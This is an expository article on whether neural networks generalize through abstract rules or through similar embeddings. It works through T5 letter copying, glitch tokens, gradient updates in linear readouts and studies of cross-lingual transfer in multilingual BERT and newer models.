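# How neural networks imitate abstract rules through similar embeddings, and how to rule this out

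## Abstract rules, embeddings and two routes to the same answer

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network gives the right outputs for a collection of examples. The trained network is useful because it generalizes, which means it also gives right outputs for inputs that were not in the collection. For example, a language model that has practised a task on some words, or in one language, can often perform it on other words or in another language. It may do so because it has learned a rule, or because it represents a new word much like an old one and therefore responds to both in the same way. On an ordinary test, both explanations predict the same answers.

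Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, trained T5, a language model from 2020, to repeat strings of the letters a to j and then tested it on strings of the letters k to t. It repeated practically all of them correctly. T5's earlier training on general text had included all twenty letters, but its training on repeating strings had included only a to j.

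T5 may have learned to repeat whatever it receives. Then k is no harder than a, because the rule doesn't depend on the letter. The alternative has to explain how T5 answers k with k, which was not among the answers it had practised. Suppose earlier training had left T5 with a separate tendency to repeat each letter from a to t, and practice on ten of these letters changes the network in a way that brings out their tendencies. If the network represents all single letters by similar lists of numbers, the same change brings out the tendencies of the other ten, and T5 repeats k without a rule that covers all inputs. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues propose part of this explanation. They treat reproducing a letter as a mapping that the model learns separately for each one, and they think T5's earlier training had already prepared it.

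### What makes a rule abstract

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call a rule abstract if it does not refer to specific input identities. "Map any input to itself" is abstract in this sense, whereas "map a to a and b to b" is not, because it refers to particular inputs. This holds even if a and b are the only symbols the system can take in, in which case the two rules give the same output for every possible input. Abstractness is therefore a property of how a system gets to its answer, and a complete table of its inputs and outputs would not reveal it. A rule can also be abstract when the vocabulary is finite, as it is in every real machine.

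People learn some abstract rules effortlessly. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) gives the example of an artificial language in which every word consists of one letter written twice. A learner who has never seen Y or Z in that language will presumably accept YY as a possible word and reject YZ, because the rule depends only on whether the two letters are the same.

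In an associative mechanism, a response learned for some inputs spreads to others because their internal vectors are similar. This can be useful. A program that has learned to treat "excellent" as a sign of a favourable review should react to "superb" in the same way. But the mechanism can fail when similarity is a poor guide to the right answer, and identifying those cases requires knowing what the vectors are.

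### Tokens and their embeddings

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model with public weights, has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, one of which is "Infrastructure" (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*).

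The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector, or list of numbers, for every vocabulary entry. This vector is called the token's input embedding. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, it has 1,152 numbers in the 1B version and 5,376 in the 27B version. A letter such as k enters the network only as its embedding, without its shape or sound.

Comparing two vectors mostly comes down to the dot product: multiply the first number of one by the first number of the other, do the same with the second numbers and so on, and add up the products. The textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), *Speech and Language Processing*, has an example with vectors of only three numbers, which count how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Digital" has the vector (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" has (5, 3982, 3325), so their dot product is

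5 × 5 + 1683 × 3982 + 1670 × 3325 = 12,254,481.

The figure is large partly because both words are common, and common words have long vectors when the numbers are counts. Cosine similarity takes this effect out by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, where the length is the square root of a vector's dot product with itself. Here the lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188:

12,254,481 / (2,371 × 5,188) ≈ 0.996.

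The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. "Cherry", with the vector (442, 8, 2), has a cosine of only 0.018 with "information".

Cosine similarity is calculated the same way for a language model's embeddings as for vectors of counts. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen Gemma 3 tokens with one another and found an average cosine of 0.09 in the 1B version and 0.01 in the 27B version. The embeddings of two random tokens are therefore close to perpendicular on average.

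### Layers, attention and training

T5 and most current language models are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, and part of what it adds comes from attention. For each token, attention takes dot products between a vector computed from that token and vectors computed from the tokens it can use, then converts the results into weights. It then takes a weighted sum of another set of vectors computed from those tokens, which moves information from one position in the text to another.

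A hidden state is the vector that the network holds for a token after mixing in the context. "Bank" has one input embedding, but its hidden state after "river" differs from its hidden state after "savings". Embedding similarity can refer to either kind of vector. The distinction matters because two tokens with dissimilar input embeddings can still have similar hidden states some layers later.

The model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last hidden state with that token's output vector. The token with the highest score is the most probable next token. To repeat k, the model therefore has to produce a hidden state that has a higher dot product with k's output vector than with any other. In Gemma 3, the input embeddings and the output vectors come from the same table.

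Models are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large body of text, and it learns its embeddings along with its other weights. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of examples of one task. Zero-shot transfer is success on a task in a language or vocabulary for which the model was trained on no examples of that task. T5's success with the letters k to t is a mild case, because the model had no training examples of repeating those letters but had already learned an embedding for each of them in pretraining. A symbol without a learned embedding would have been a harder test.

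### Where the two routes part

A rule and an association give the same answer as long as a new input has an ordinary embedding, close to those of inputs with the same right answer. They can give different answers when the embedding is misleading or strange.

Psychologists have long run experiments with people on cases where a rule and overall similarity lead to the same answer, and *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted these experiments to machines. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep", and then has to name a green circle. A learner who uses only colour answers "dax", and so does one who uses overall similarity, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and has nothing in common with the fep. The test is zero-shot, since no circle occurred in training,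 but the answer doesn't show which method the learner used.

Adding a purple circle, also a fep, to the training examples does not change what the colour rule predicts. But the green circle now resembles the dax in colour and the new fep in shape, so a learner that relies on similarity can only guess. The resulting drop in accuracy measures how much a learner relies on similarity. Dasgupta and colleagues ran this test with points in a plane instead of coloured shapes. A linear classifier showed no drop, a method that compares inputs with stored examples showed a large one, and small neural networks fell in between, with larger drops for the bigger networks. The rule "green things are daxes" is not abstract in the strict sense above, because it mentions green, but the same test can be applied to abstract rules by placing the test input near training examples whose answer would be wrong for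 it.

Strange embeddings turn up by accident in working models. For *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) put each of the 50,257 tokens of OpenAI's GPT-3 into a request to repeat it. The vast majority came back correctly, but 374 problem cases remained after a second round with ChatGPT. About 241 of these were mostly harmless word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so were odder, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which ChatGPT repeated as "distribute".

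The likely cause is that developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some vocabulary entries hardly ever occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that in models with separate input and output tables, training barely changes the input embeddings of such tokens. They stay near their small starting values, or weight decay, if used, steadily shrinks them towards zero. The training data of the model OLMo is public, so Land and Bartolo could check this. The measures they computed from OLMo's embeddings closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

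The problem persists in newer models. Tang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B fails the instruction "Repeat the string" for 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, about 7 per cent. Their count requires an exact match and covers every fragment in the vocabulary, so some of these failures may not come from a neglected embedding. When they replaced troublesome tokens with sequences of ordinary tokens that spell the same characters, this repaired about 85 per cent of the tokens that had failed at repetition. The text and the model's weights stayed the same, so only the input vectors differed. They had selected each replacement because it worked on trial prompts, but the final test used other prompts.

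The failures show that Qwen3.8-27B's success at copying depends on the state of its embeddings, which tests on ordinary words would never reveal. They don't show that the model lacks a general rule for repeating, because even a perfectly abstract rule has to read its input from an embedding and produce its output through an output vector, and it will fail if either is defective.

Lazić and colleagues deliberately produced the same sort of failure. They trained small transformers from scratch on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?", and kept 100 tokens out of the training data. The standard model solved puzzles with familiar tokens but failed on those with held-out tokens. During training, the vectors of the held-out tokens had become nearly identical, which makes these tokens hard to distinguish. Gemma 3 shows a milder form of this. The 99 tokens that Google deliberately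 left unused have an average cosine similarity to one another of 0.78 in the 1B version and 0.24 in the 27B version, far higher than for ordinary tokens.

### The associative route as a chain

For an association to pass as a rule, three things have to happen:

1. Training gives some inputs similar embeddings or hidden states.
2. Learning a task attaches an answer to a region or a direction in the space of these vectors, and not to the individual inputs.
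3. A new input whose vector lies in that region, or points in that direction, inherits the answer.

The first link is the best understood. Linguists observed in the 1950s that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, which is called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word that few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard occur in similar sentences. Word2vec, an early method for learning embeddings, uses context to adjust word vectors that start out random. Whenever "apricot" occurs next to "jam", training adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the dot product between the vector for "apricot" and the vector for "jam" as a neighbour. It also lowers the dot product between the vector for "apricot"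 and the neighbour vectors of a few randomly drawn words, such as "Tolstoy". Words that share many neighbours receive many of the same adjustments, so their vectors end up close together.

The other two links apply when someone trains a classifier on such vectors, for instance to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A classifier that works on the words themselves cannot use a word that was missing from its training examples. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a classifier that works on embeddings can, provided it has seen words with similar meanings. It has learned which vectors go with a favourable review, so it treats a new word with a similar vector as a sign of a favourable review too.

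The inherited answer can be wrong. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, which tends to make their vectors similar, so a network that has learned to give an answer for vectors near that of "hot" is liable to give it for "cold" as well.

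## How similar embeddings carry an answer from one input to another

In the simplest kind of network, we can calculate exactly how much an answer learned for one input, such as "hot", carries over to any other, such as "cold". The embeddings in this network stay fixed, and the only trainable part is a linear readout, a single vector of weights w. An input's score is the dot product of w and the input's embedding, and the sign of the score determines which of two answers the network gives.

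### One training step

Suppose the network trains on an input with embedding a, and its score falls short of the target by an error d. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score. In a linear readout this amounts to adding a multiple of a to the weights, and the step size r sets how large a multiple:

new w = w + r d a

Another input, with embedding b, had the score w · b. Its score is now

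(w + r d a) · b = w · b + r d (a · b).

Training on a has therefore changed the score of b by r × d × (a · b), although b took no part in the step. If the dot product is positive, b's score moves in the same direction as a's. If it is zero, b's score stays put, and if it is negative, b's score moves the opposite way. (This is for squared error. With the usual loss for classification, d is the gap between the target probability and the predicted one.)

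As an example, let a positive score mean "living" and a negative one "lifeless", and take the English word "cat" and the German words "Katze" (cat) and "Stein" (stone), with these embeddings:

- cat: (1, 0)
- Katze: (0.9, 0.3)
- Stein: (0, 1)

The readout starts with weights of zero and trains on cat with a target of 2 and on Stein with a target of −1. These two embeddings are perpendicular, so training on one doesn't change the other's score, and the weights settle at (2, −1). Katze, which was not in the training data, scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.5. The network correctly classifies it as living, and a test would count this as zero-shot transfer.

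The weights are 2 times the embedding of cat minus the embedding of Stein, so Katze's score is 2 times its dot product with cat (1.8) minus its dot product with Stein (0.3). Any linear readout that starts at zero likewise scores a new input by a weighted sum of that input's dot products with the training inputs. In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) trace this idea to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who observed in 1957 that generalization from one item to another falls off exponentially with the distance between their mental representations.

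If we move Katze to (−0.5, 0.8) and change nothing else, its score becomes 2 × (−0.5) − 0.8 = −1.8, so the answer flips to "lifeless". Katze still means cat, but its vector is now near Stein's, so the network gives it the same answer as Stein. A network that followed the abstract rule "repeat whatever you are given" would still answer Katze with Katze, as long as it could tell the new vector apart from those of other words.

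### How far apart two scores can be

Closeness also limits how differently a readout can treat two inputs. The difference between their scores is w · (a − b), and a dot product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Hence

difference in scores ≤ length of w × distance between a and b.

In the example, w has a length of about 2.24 and the original Katze lies about 0.32 from cat, so the scores of cat and Katze can differ by at most 0.71. Since cat scores 2, Katze must score at least 1.29 and so gets the same answer. After the move, the distance is 1.7 and the limit rises to 3.80. The actual difference is 3.8, almost the largest possible.

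The bound makes it harder to give similar inputs different answers. To give cat and the original Katze scores that are 3 apart, the weight vector would need a length of at least 9.5, more than four times its present length. Training can lengthen the weight vector, but this also magnifies differences between embeddings that are irrelevant to the task.

For a deeper network, the Lipschitz constant takes the place of the length of w. It is the smallest number K such that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than K times the distance between the inputs. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on K, but the product grows quickly. For twenty layers that can each double a distance, the bound is about a million. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025)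 points out that this matters little in practice, since a real model has only finitely many possible inputs.

The bounds for working transformers are nevertheless too loose to be useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained the weights of transformers with 145 million parameters during training so that they could calculate a bound. A model with a bound below 10 reached only 21.2 per cent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which would allow two inputs a millionth apart to have outputs 10^258 apart. The network's activations stayed far below this worst case, with a maximum of 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

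So in a deep transformer, inputs with similar embeddings often receive similar answers, but they don't have to. The simple bound becomes exact again at the last step, where the model takes the dot product of the last hidden state with each output vector. If two inputs have nearly the same last hidden state, the model must give each possible next token nearly the same score for both.

### Training a deep network

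The update formula carries over better than the bound. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this influence into a prediction gap, a similarity and a normalization. For the first token of an answer, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes it, a small training step on a has this effect on the log-probabilities for b:

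change ≈ −r × A(b) × K(b, a) × G(a)

G(a) is the gap between the prediction and the target, so it corresponds to the error d with the opposite sign. A(b) accounts for probabilities having to add up to one. K(b, a) (not the Lipschitz constant) replaces the dot product of the embeddings. It consists of dot products between gradients, which list how much each weight in the network affects the scores for b and for a. In a linear readout, the gradient of an input's score is the input's embedding, so K reduces to a · b.

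K can change as the network learns. If it stayed the same throughout fine-tuning, answers would spread along similarities fixed in pretraining, as in the cat example. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that it often held when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. In larger models, *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that K changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine above 0.99 between its initial and later values. This stability is not guaranteed, but *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can enforce it.

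A large K is not enough to show that a mechanism is associative. If a network already repeats letters by a general rule, it processes the letters a and k in the same way, so practice on a will also improve its performance on k, whatever their embeddings. K can also be large when the input embeddings are perpendicular. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) reports networks that generalize to items with new features, although both supporters and critics of neural networks have commonly assumed that generalization requires shared features. The mechanism is associative if K is large because the embeddings are similar, so that moving them apart makes K smaller.

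### Where the similarity comes from

In pretraining the embeddings change too, and training a transformer pulls words with similar uses together, much as word2vec does. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, derived the updates for a transformer that learns to predict the next token. The most direct path runs from a token's embedding straight to the output. Along this path, training pushes the embedding towards the output vectors of the tokens that follow it in the text:

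push on a token's embedding = frequency of the token × average output vector of its followers

A second term subtracts the followers that the model already predicts. Tokens with similar followers thus receive similar pushes.

Yao and colleagues checked this on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens, they measured how well the cosine similarity of two tokens' embeddings correlated with the similarity of the distributions of tokens that follow them. The correlation rose from almost zero to a peak early in training, then fell to a lower, stable level. By then the embeddings also reflected which other tokens had come earlier in the text. The analysis assumes small initial weights, which cause the network to learn the simplest statistics first.

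Much of the structure of embeddings is already present in the text. When Yao and colleagues plotted the follower distributions alone, without any network, numbers formed a line in roughly the right order and the days of the week formed a circle. Colours, countries, family roles and programming languages formed separate groups. "Cat" and "Katze" seldom have the same neighbours, so it is less obvious how their embeddings could become similar. However, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues cite embedding similarity as a suggested explanation for transfer between languages in multilingual BERT.

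### Where similarity misleads

Tokens used in similar ways can still need different answers. Yao and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers from 1 to 40 with wraparound, as on a clock. Over all pairs, each number leads to every answer equally often, so the numbers cannot be distinguished by how often each answer follows them. Early in training, the embeddings pointed in almost the same direction and the networks made no progress on the task. They learned it only after the embeddings began to reflect which answers go with which pairs.

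In a related experiment, the network added two numbers from 1 to 20 and gave the remainder after dividing the sum by M. When M was 4, 5, 10 or 20, every number again had the same answer statistics, and the network needed thousands of passes through the data to reach 95 per cent accuracy. For the other values tested, it typically needed a few hundred. In the clock task, networks with fixed random embeddings at first learned faster than networks with trainable embeddings, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular and so keep the numbers apart. This suggests that similar embeddings caused the delay. The delay was temporary because the training data covered every pair, so the error on each pair kept pushing the numbers apart, which can't happen for an input the network first sees at test time.

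Other things being equal, if one token is a thousand times rarer than another, training moves its embedding a thousandth as much per step. The rare token's embedding therefore stays close to where it started, as with the rarely trained vocabulary entries of GPT-3 and Qwen, and any answer it gets from its neighbours is accidental. Even a frequent token's embedding may change little if the token receives little attention. In a task where only one token in each sequence of eight mattered, attention to the other seven fell to almost zero, and their embeddings changed little after that.

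The vectors may also group inputs by a property irrelevant to the task. When Yao and colleagues trained a network on multiplication, its early embeddings put 3, 6 and 12 in one group and 5, 10 and 20 in another. This grouping reflects which products the numbers produce, but it does not help tell odd from even. A readout that learned from these vectors that 3 is odd would tend to classify 6 and 12 as odd too. Other properties, such as whether two tokens are equal, belong to the pair rather than to a single token.

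### Wording and meaning in large models

Large language models can give sentences with different meanings similar vectors because their wording is similar. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* with sets of three sentences. One set contains "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", a paraphrase that begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table", and a copy of the original in which the boxes are closed. The model passes if the vectors of the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector of the altered copy.

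Rizwan and colleagues ran the test at every layer of models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, and on two models trained specifically to represent meaning. Errors occurred throughout the networks but were less frequent in the later layers. The two specialized models were almost perfect when the altered copy named a different person or place, but did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the pizza box example.

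These errors affect tools that rely on similarity. BERTScore rates a summary by the cosine similarity between the summary's hidden states and those of a reference text. For each of 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a passage that reused the document's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this passage at least as highly as the genuine summary in 64 per cent of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text, did so in 20 per cent.

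The experiment that comes closest to the update formula is one on editing facts. Rizwan and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 successive edits directly to the weights of Llama-3-8B, changing facts such as where Justin Fleming comes from. They then tested the model on facts that should have stayed the same, such as where Andrew Durante comes from, using wording that was either similar to the edit's or very different. The model's top answer changed for 56.6 per cent of the prompts with similar wording and 49.3 per cent of those with different wording. The probabilities of the leading answers also shifted more for similar wording, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.290 against 0.242.

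AlphaEdit is designed to prevent such side effects. It makes the change in the weights perpendicular to the vectors of a chosen set of inputs, so their outputs at the edited layer stay the same, just as training on cat did not change Stein's score. Inputs outside the set are not protected, and the edit should affect a prompt more if its vector resembles that of the edited prompt. The higher figures for similar wording fit this explanation, but Rizwan and colleagues varied the wording, not the vectors themselves. About half of the top answers also changed when the wording was different, so most of the disturbance must have another cause.

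## Evidence from multilingual models that transfer follows embedding similarity

Multilingual BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learned to fill in missing words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training data did not mark which language a sentence was in or which words were translations of each other. Yet after fine-tuning on a task in English, it can also do the task in other languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it to label English words as nouns, verbs and so on. It then correctly labelled 97 per cent of the words in new English text, 89 per cent in German and 92 per cent in Italian, without any labelled examples in German or Italian.

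The associative explanation is that pretraining gave "cat" and "Katze" similar vectors, so a model that learns a label for one also applies it to the other. Two languages are aligned to the degree that translations between them have similar embeddings or hidden states. If the explanation is right, there should be more transfer between better aligned languages, and changing the alignment should change the transfer.

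### Shared words as anchors

Pires and colleagues suggested that words with different neighbours could end up with similar vectors because numbers, web addresses and other tokens that occur in every language act as anchors. Each anchor has one embedding, shared by all the languages. On their account, German and English words that occur near the same anchors develop similar embeddings, then so do the words near those words, until the two languages' embeddings overlap.

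Shared words could also help more directly, since a model that has seen "Berlin" labelled as a place in English training data can recognize it in a German test. Pires and colleagues checked this by having models find the names of people, places and organizations in 16 languages. A BERT trained only on English scored lower when the training and test names shared fewer word pieces, and scored near zero when the languages used different scripts. Multilingual BERT's scores hardly depended on overlap, and were between 40 and 70 out of 100 even when there was almost none. After learning to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, multilingual BERT labelled 91 per cent of words correctly in Hindi, which uses Devanagari.

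Transfer therefore doesn't require the same words to appear again at test time, though anchors could still have aligned the languages during pretraining. It does seem to require pretraining on text written in the same form as the test text. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Hindi and English and tested it on sentences that mix the two. It labelled 87 per cent of words correctly when the Hindi words were in Devanagari, but only 50 per cent when they were in Latin letters, a spelling that its pretraining had not prepared it for. Differences in word order also reduce accuracy, which averaged 82 per cent for transfer between languages that put the verb between subject and object, as English does, and 67 per cent for transfer from these to languages that put the verb last.

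In a further test on the hidden states, Pires and colleagues averaged the difference between the German and English vectors over 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, then added this average to the vector of each English sentence. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German vector then belonged to the correct translation more than half the time. The vectors of the two languages are therefore in different places but arranged similarly.

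A linear readout can cope with a shift of this kind. If an English sentence has the vector a and its German translation has a + v, with the same v for every sentence, then the German score is

w · (a + v) = w · a + w · v.

Every German score differs from its English counterpart by the same amount, w · v. If v is perpendicular to w, this amount is zero and all the answers are the same in both languages, however far apart the two languages' embeddings are.

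### Raising the alignment

Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Multilingual Alignment of Contextual Word Representations*, measured alignment in multilingual BERT and then tried to increase it. Their test starts with the hidden state of a word in a sentence, for example "apple" in "I ate the apple", and searches for the most similar hidden state among all the words of a German text that contains the translation. The search succeeds only if it finds "Apfel" in the translation of that sentence, rather than in another sentence. Cao and colleagues ran the search in both directions on 1,024 sentence pairs per language from the European Parliament, excluding words spelled identically in both languages. They measured similarity with a cosine corrected for vectors that are close to nearly all others.

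To measure transfer, the researchers fine-tuned the model on English examples of a reasoning task. The task is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the model in five other languages on XNLI, a translated version of the task.

To increase alignment, they first trained the network on 250,000 translated sentence pairs per language. This training reduced the squared distance between the hidden states of each pair of matching words, while a penalty kept the English hidden states close to their original values. The table shows the percentage of successful searches and the accuracy on XNLI before and after this training.

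| Language | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 13.9 | 49.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Bulgarian | 19.5 | 50.7 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| German | 26.1 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| French | 28.3 | 48.6 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Spanish | 32.5 | 51.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 |

Before the treatment, the languages ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. The treatment raised average retrieval from 24.1 to 50.3 per cent and average accuracy by 2.78 points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points in Bulgarian and 4.4 in Greek, which brought each language within 0.2 points of a model that Cao and colleagues trained on the English examples machine-translated into that language. Accuracy in English barely changed.

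### Is alignment the cause?

Cao and colleagues conclude that alignment is "causally predictive" of transfer. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they intervened on alignment, and the gains fit their conclusion. Retrieval rose most for Greek and Bulgarian, then for German, French and Spanish, and accuracy rose in nearly the same order. The average gain also grew with more parallel text, from 1.1 points with 10,000 sentence pairs per language to 2.1 with 50,000 and 2.8 with 250,000.

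But the pattern comes from only five languages. Greek and Bulgarian, the only two with a different script from English, started lowest, so they had the most room to improve for any reason. After the treatment, retrieval was almost equal across the five languages, yet accuracy still ranged from 71.4 to 75.5. French had the lowest retrieval and the second-highest accuracy. The remaining differences must come from something other than alignment, at least as this test measures it.

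Training on 250,000 parallel Greek sentences might also have made the model better at Greek, besides aligning its vectors with those of English. Training on the same sentences with the pairs scrambled would have helped to separate the two effects, but Cao and colleagues did not report such a run. They did find a gain of 0.8 points for Urdu when the parallel text came from the Quran, which has little in common with the test sentences. That makes it less likely that the model only picked up useful subject matter, but the gain is small.

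They also tried a gentler treatment, which rotates all the vectors of a language together to bring them closer to the English ones. A rotation leaves the distances within the language unchanged. It raised average retrieval by 5.9 points, to 30.0 per cent, but average accuracy in the five languages by only 0.14 points. This counts only slightly against the causal claim, because the rise in retrieval was small. If accuracy had improved at the same rate as under the stronger treatment, it would still have gained only about 0.6 points, which is hard to tell from 0.14 on a test with 5,000 items per language.

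A deeper limitation is that Cao and colleagues measured and changed hidden states, not input embeddings. "Apple" and "Apfel" might have similar hidden states because several layers of processing have extracted their shared meaning from the sentences they appear in. The results support the later links of the associative chain but don't show how the vectors became similar. Experiments on constructed languages can investigate this further, because the experimenter decides what the languages have in common.

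### New embeddings for a frozen network

Cao and colleagues found that some kinds of words were easier to match with their translations than others. When the search used only one occurrence of each word, the original model correctly matched 70 per cent of grammatical words, such as prepositions and pronouns, but only 54 per cent of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Accuracy also dropped when a word and its translation differed greatly in frequency. Cao and colleagues suggest that words align when languages use them in similar ways. A preposition has a distinctive role, whereas many different nouns fit into the same sentence.

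If similar use is enough, languages could align without any anchors. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested this with a model that had no ordinary words in common between languages:

1. They pretrained a BERT model on English alone.
2. They froze all its layers and learned a new table of input embeddings for a second language, by having the model fill in missing words in that language's Wikipedia.
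3. They fine-tuned the layers on an English task, with the English embeddings frozen.
4. They replaced the English embeddings with the new ones and tested the model in the second language.

The two languages shared only a few special markers, such as the one for the start of a text. The best version also learned new vectors for word positions and added random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning. It averaged 70.0 per cent on XNLI over 15 languages, including English. Models trained on English and the other language together averaged 70.4 per cent with a shared vocabulary and 71.1 per cent with separate ones. Transfer therefore requires neither shared words nor joint training, though both may have contributed to it in multilingual BERT.

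Artetxe and colleagues take this result to mean that a model trained on one language learns abstractions that apply to others. The model's layers can't depend on the identity of English tokens, since they also work with German ones, but they might still depend on regions of the embedding space. The frozen layers can predict missing German words only if the German embeddings suit them, so training may well have put "Katze" where those layers expect "cat". In that case, anything the model later learned about the region around "cat" would apply to "Katze" too. Accuracy on the German test would be the same under both explanations, so it isn't clear evidence for or against an abstract rule.

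Another of their methods comes closer to testing similarity between input embeddings. They learned word embeddings separately for each language, rotated them to match the English ones, and trained an English BERT on top of the matched embeddings, which they kept fixed. They then swapped in the other language's embeddings as before. This model was the best of all at sorting news documents into four topics, averaging 82.3 per cent, but it reached only 60.1 per cent on XNLI. On questions about a passage of text, it scored 39.5 out of 100, compared with 67.0 for the best jointly trained model.

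Artetxe and colleagues point out that a few keywords are often enough to identify a document's topic. Similar input embeddings should suffice for this task, because an answer learned for "shares" can spread to the German "Aktien" regardless of the rest of the sentence. The other two tasks depend more on how words combine, but the poor results there may have a simpler cause, since a rotation can leave many translations badly matched. When Artetxe and colleagues learned new embeddings through the frozen layers and added small trainable layers for each new language, the model did almost as well as joint training even on the questions, where it scored 66.8.

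### Correlations in newer models

In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) later tested the link between alignment and transfer on more languages, using 816 training runs with 12 African languages, three multilingual models and three tasks. One of their measures, the cosine gap, is the average cosine between translated sentences minus the average cosine between all pairs of sentences from the two languages. For each model and task, they calculated the gap's rank correlation with transfer, which is 1 if both put the language pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.41 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

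The relationship is real but moderate. It was weakest for judging the sentiment of tweets, where there were only 30 language pairs. When AfriBERTa was used to find names, the training language with the largest cosine gap was the best available choice for half of the target languages, compared with 9 per cent for a language picked at random.

When Idris and colleagues pooled the name-finding results of all three models, the correlation reversed to −0.18. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap, 0.035, but the worst transfer, while Serengeti had a gap of only 0.004 and transferred much better. The amount of similarity is therefore not comparable between models. We would expect this from the linear readout, because a score depends on the weights as well as the embedding.

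Family relationships between languages predicted transfer nearly as well as the cosine gap did. For the two tasks other than sentiment, the average correlation was 0.44 for family relationships and 0.50 for the cosine gap. Related languages tend to be well aligned, but they also have similar grammar and often similar words, and any of these could help transfer. Idris and colleagues therefore treat embedding similarity as a predictor of transfer, not a proven cause.

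The tiny gaps also matter for an apparent counterexample. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) compared the hidden states of English phrases with those of their translations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024. The average cosine similarity was above 0.7 in nearly every layer for all nine languages. But accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 53.67 per cent in English to 26.16 per cent in Marathi, about what guessing would give.

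That seems to show high similarity without transfer. However, Sin and colleagues give no figure for unrelated phrases. If all of the model's hidden states point in roughly the same direction, a cosine of 0.7 may have little to do with translation. In Serengeti, translations were on average only 0.004 closer than arbitrary pairs of sentences. Sin and colleagues also trained Gemma to make its internal activations for other languages closer to those for English. In Malayalam, this raised the activations by 88 per cent but accuracy on ARC-Challenge by only 1.44 points. Answering a science question takes more than matching words, so the model may have lacked something else it needed in Malayalam.

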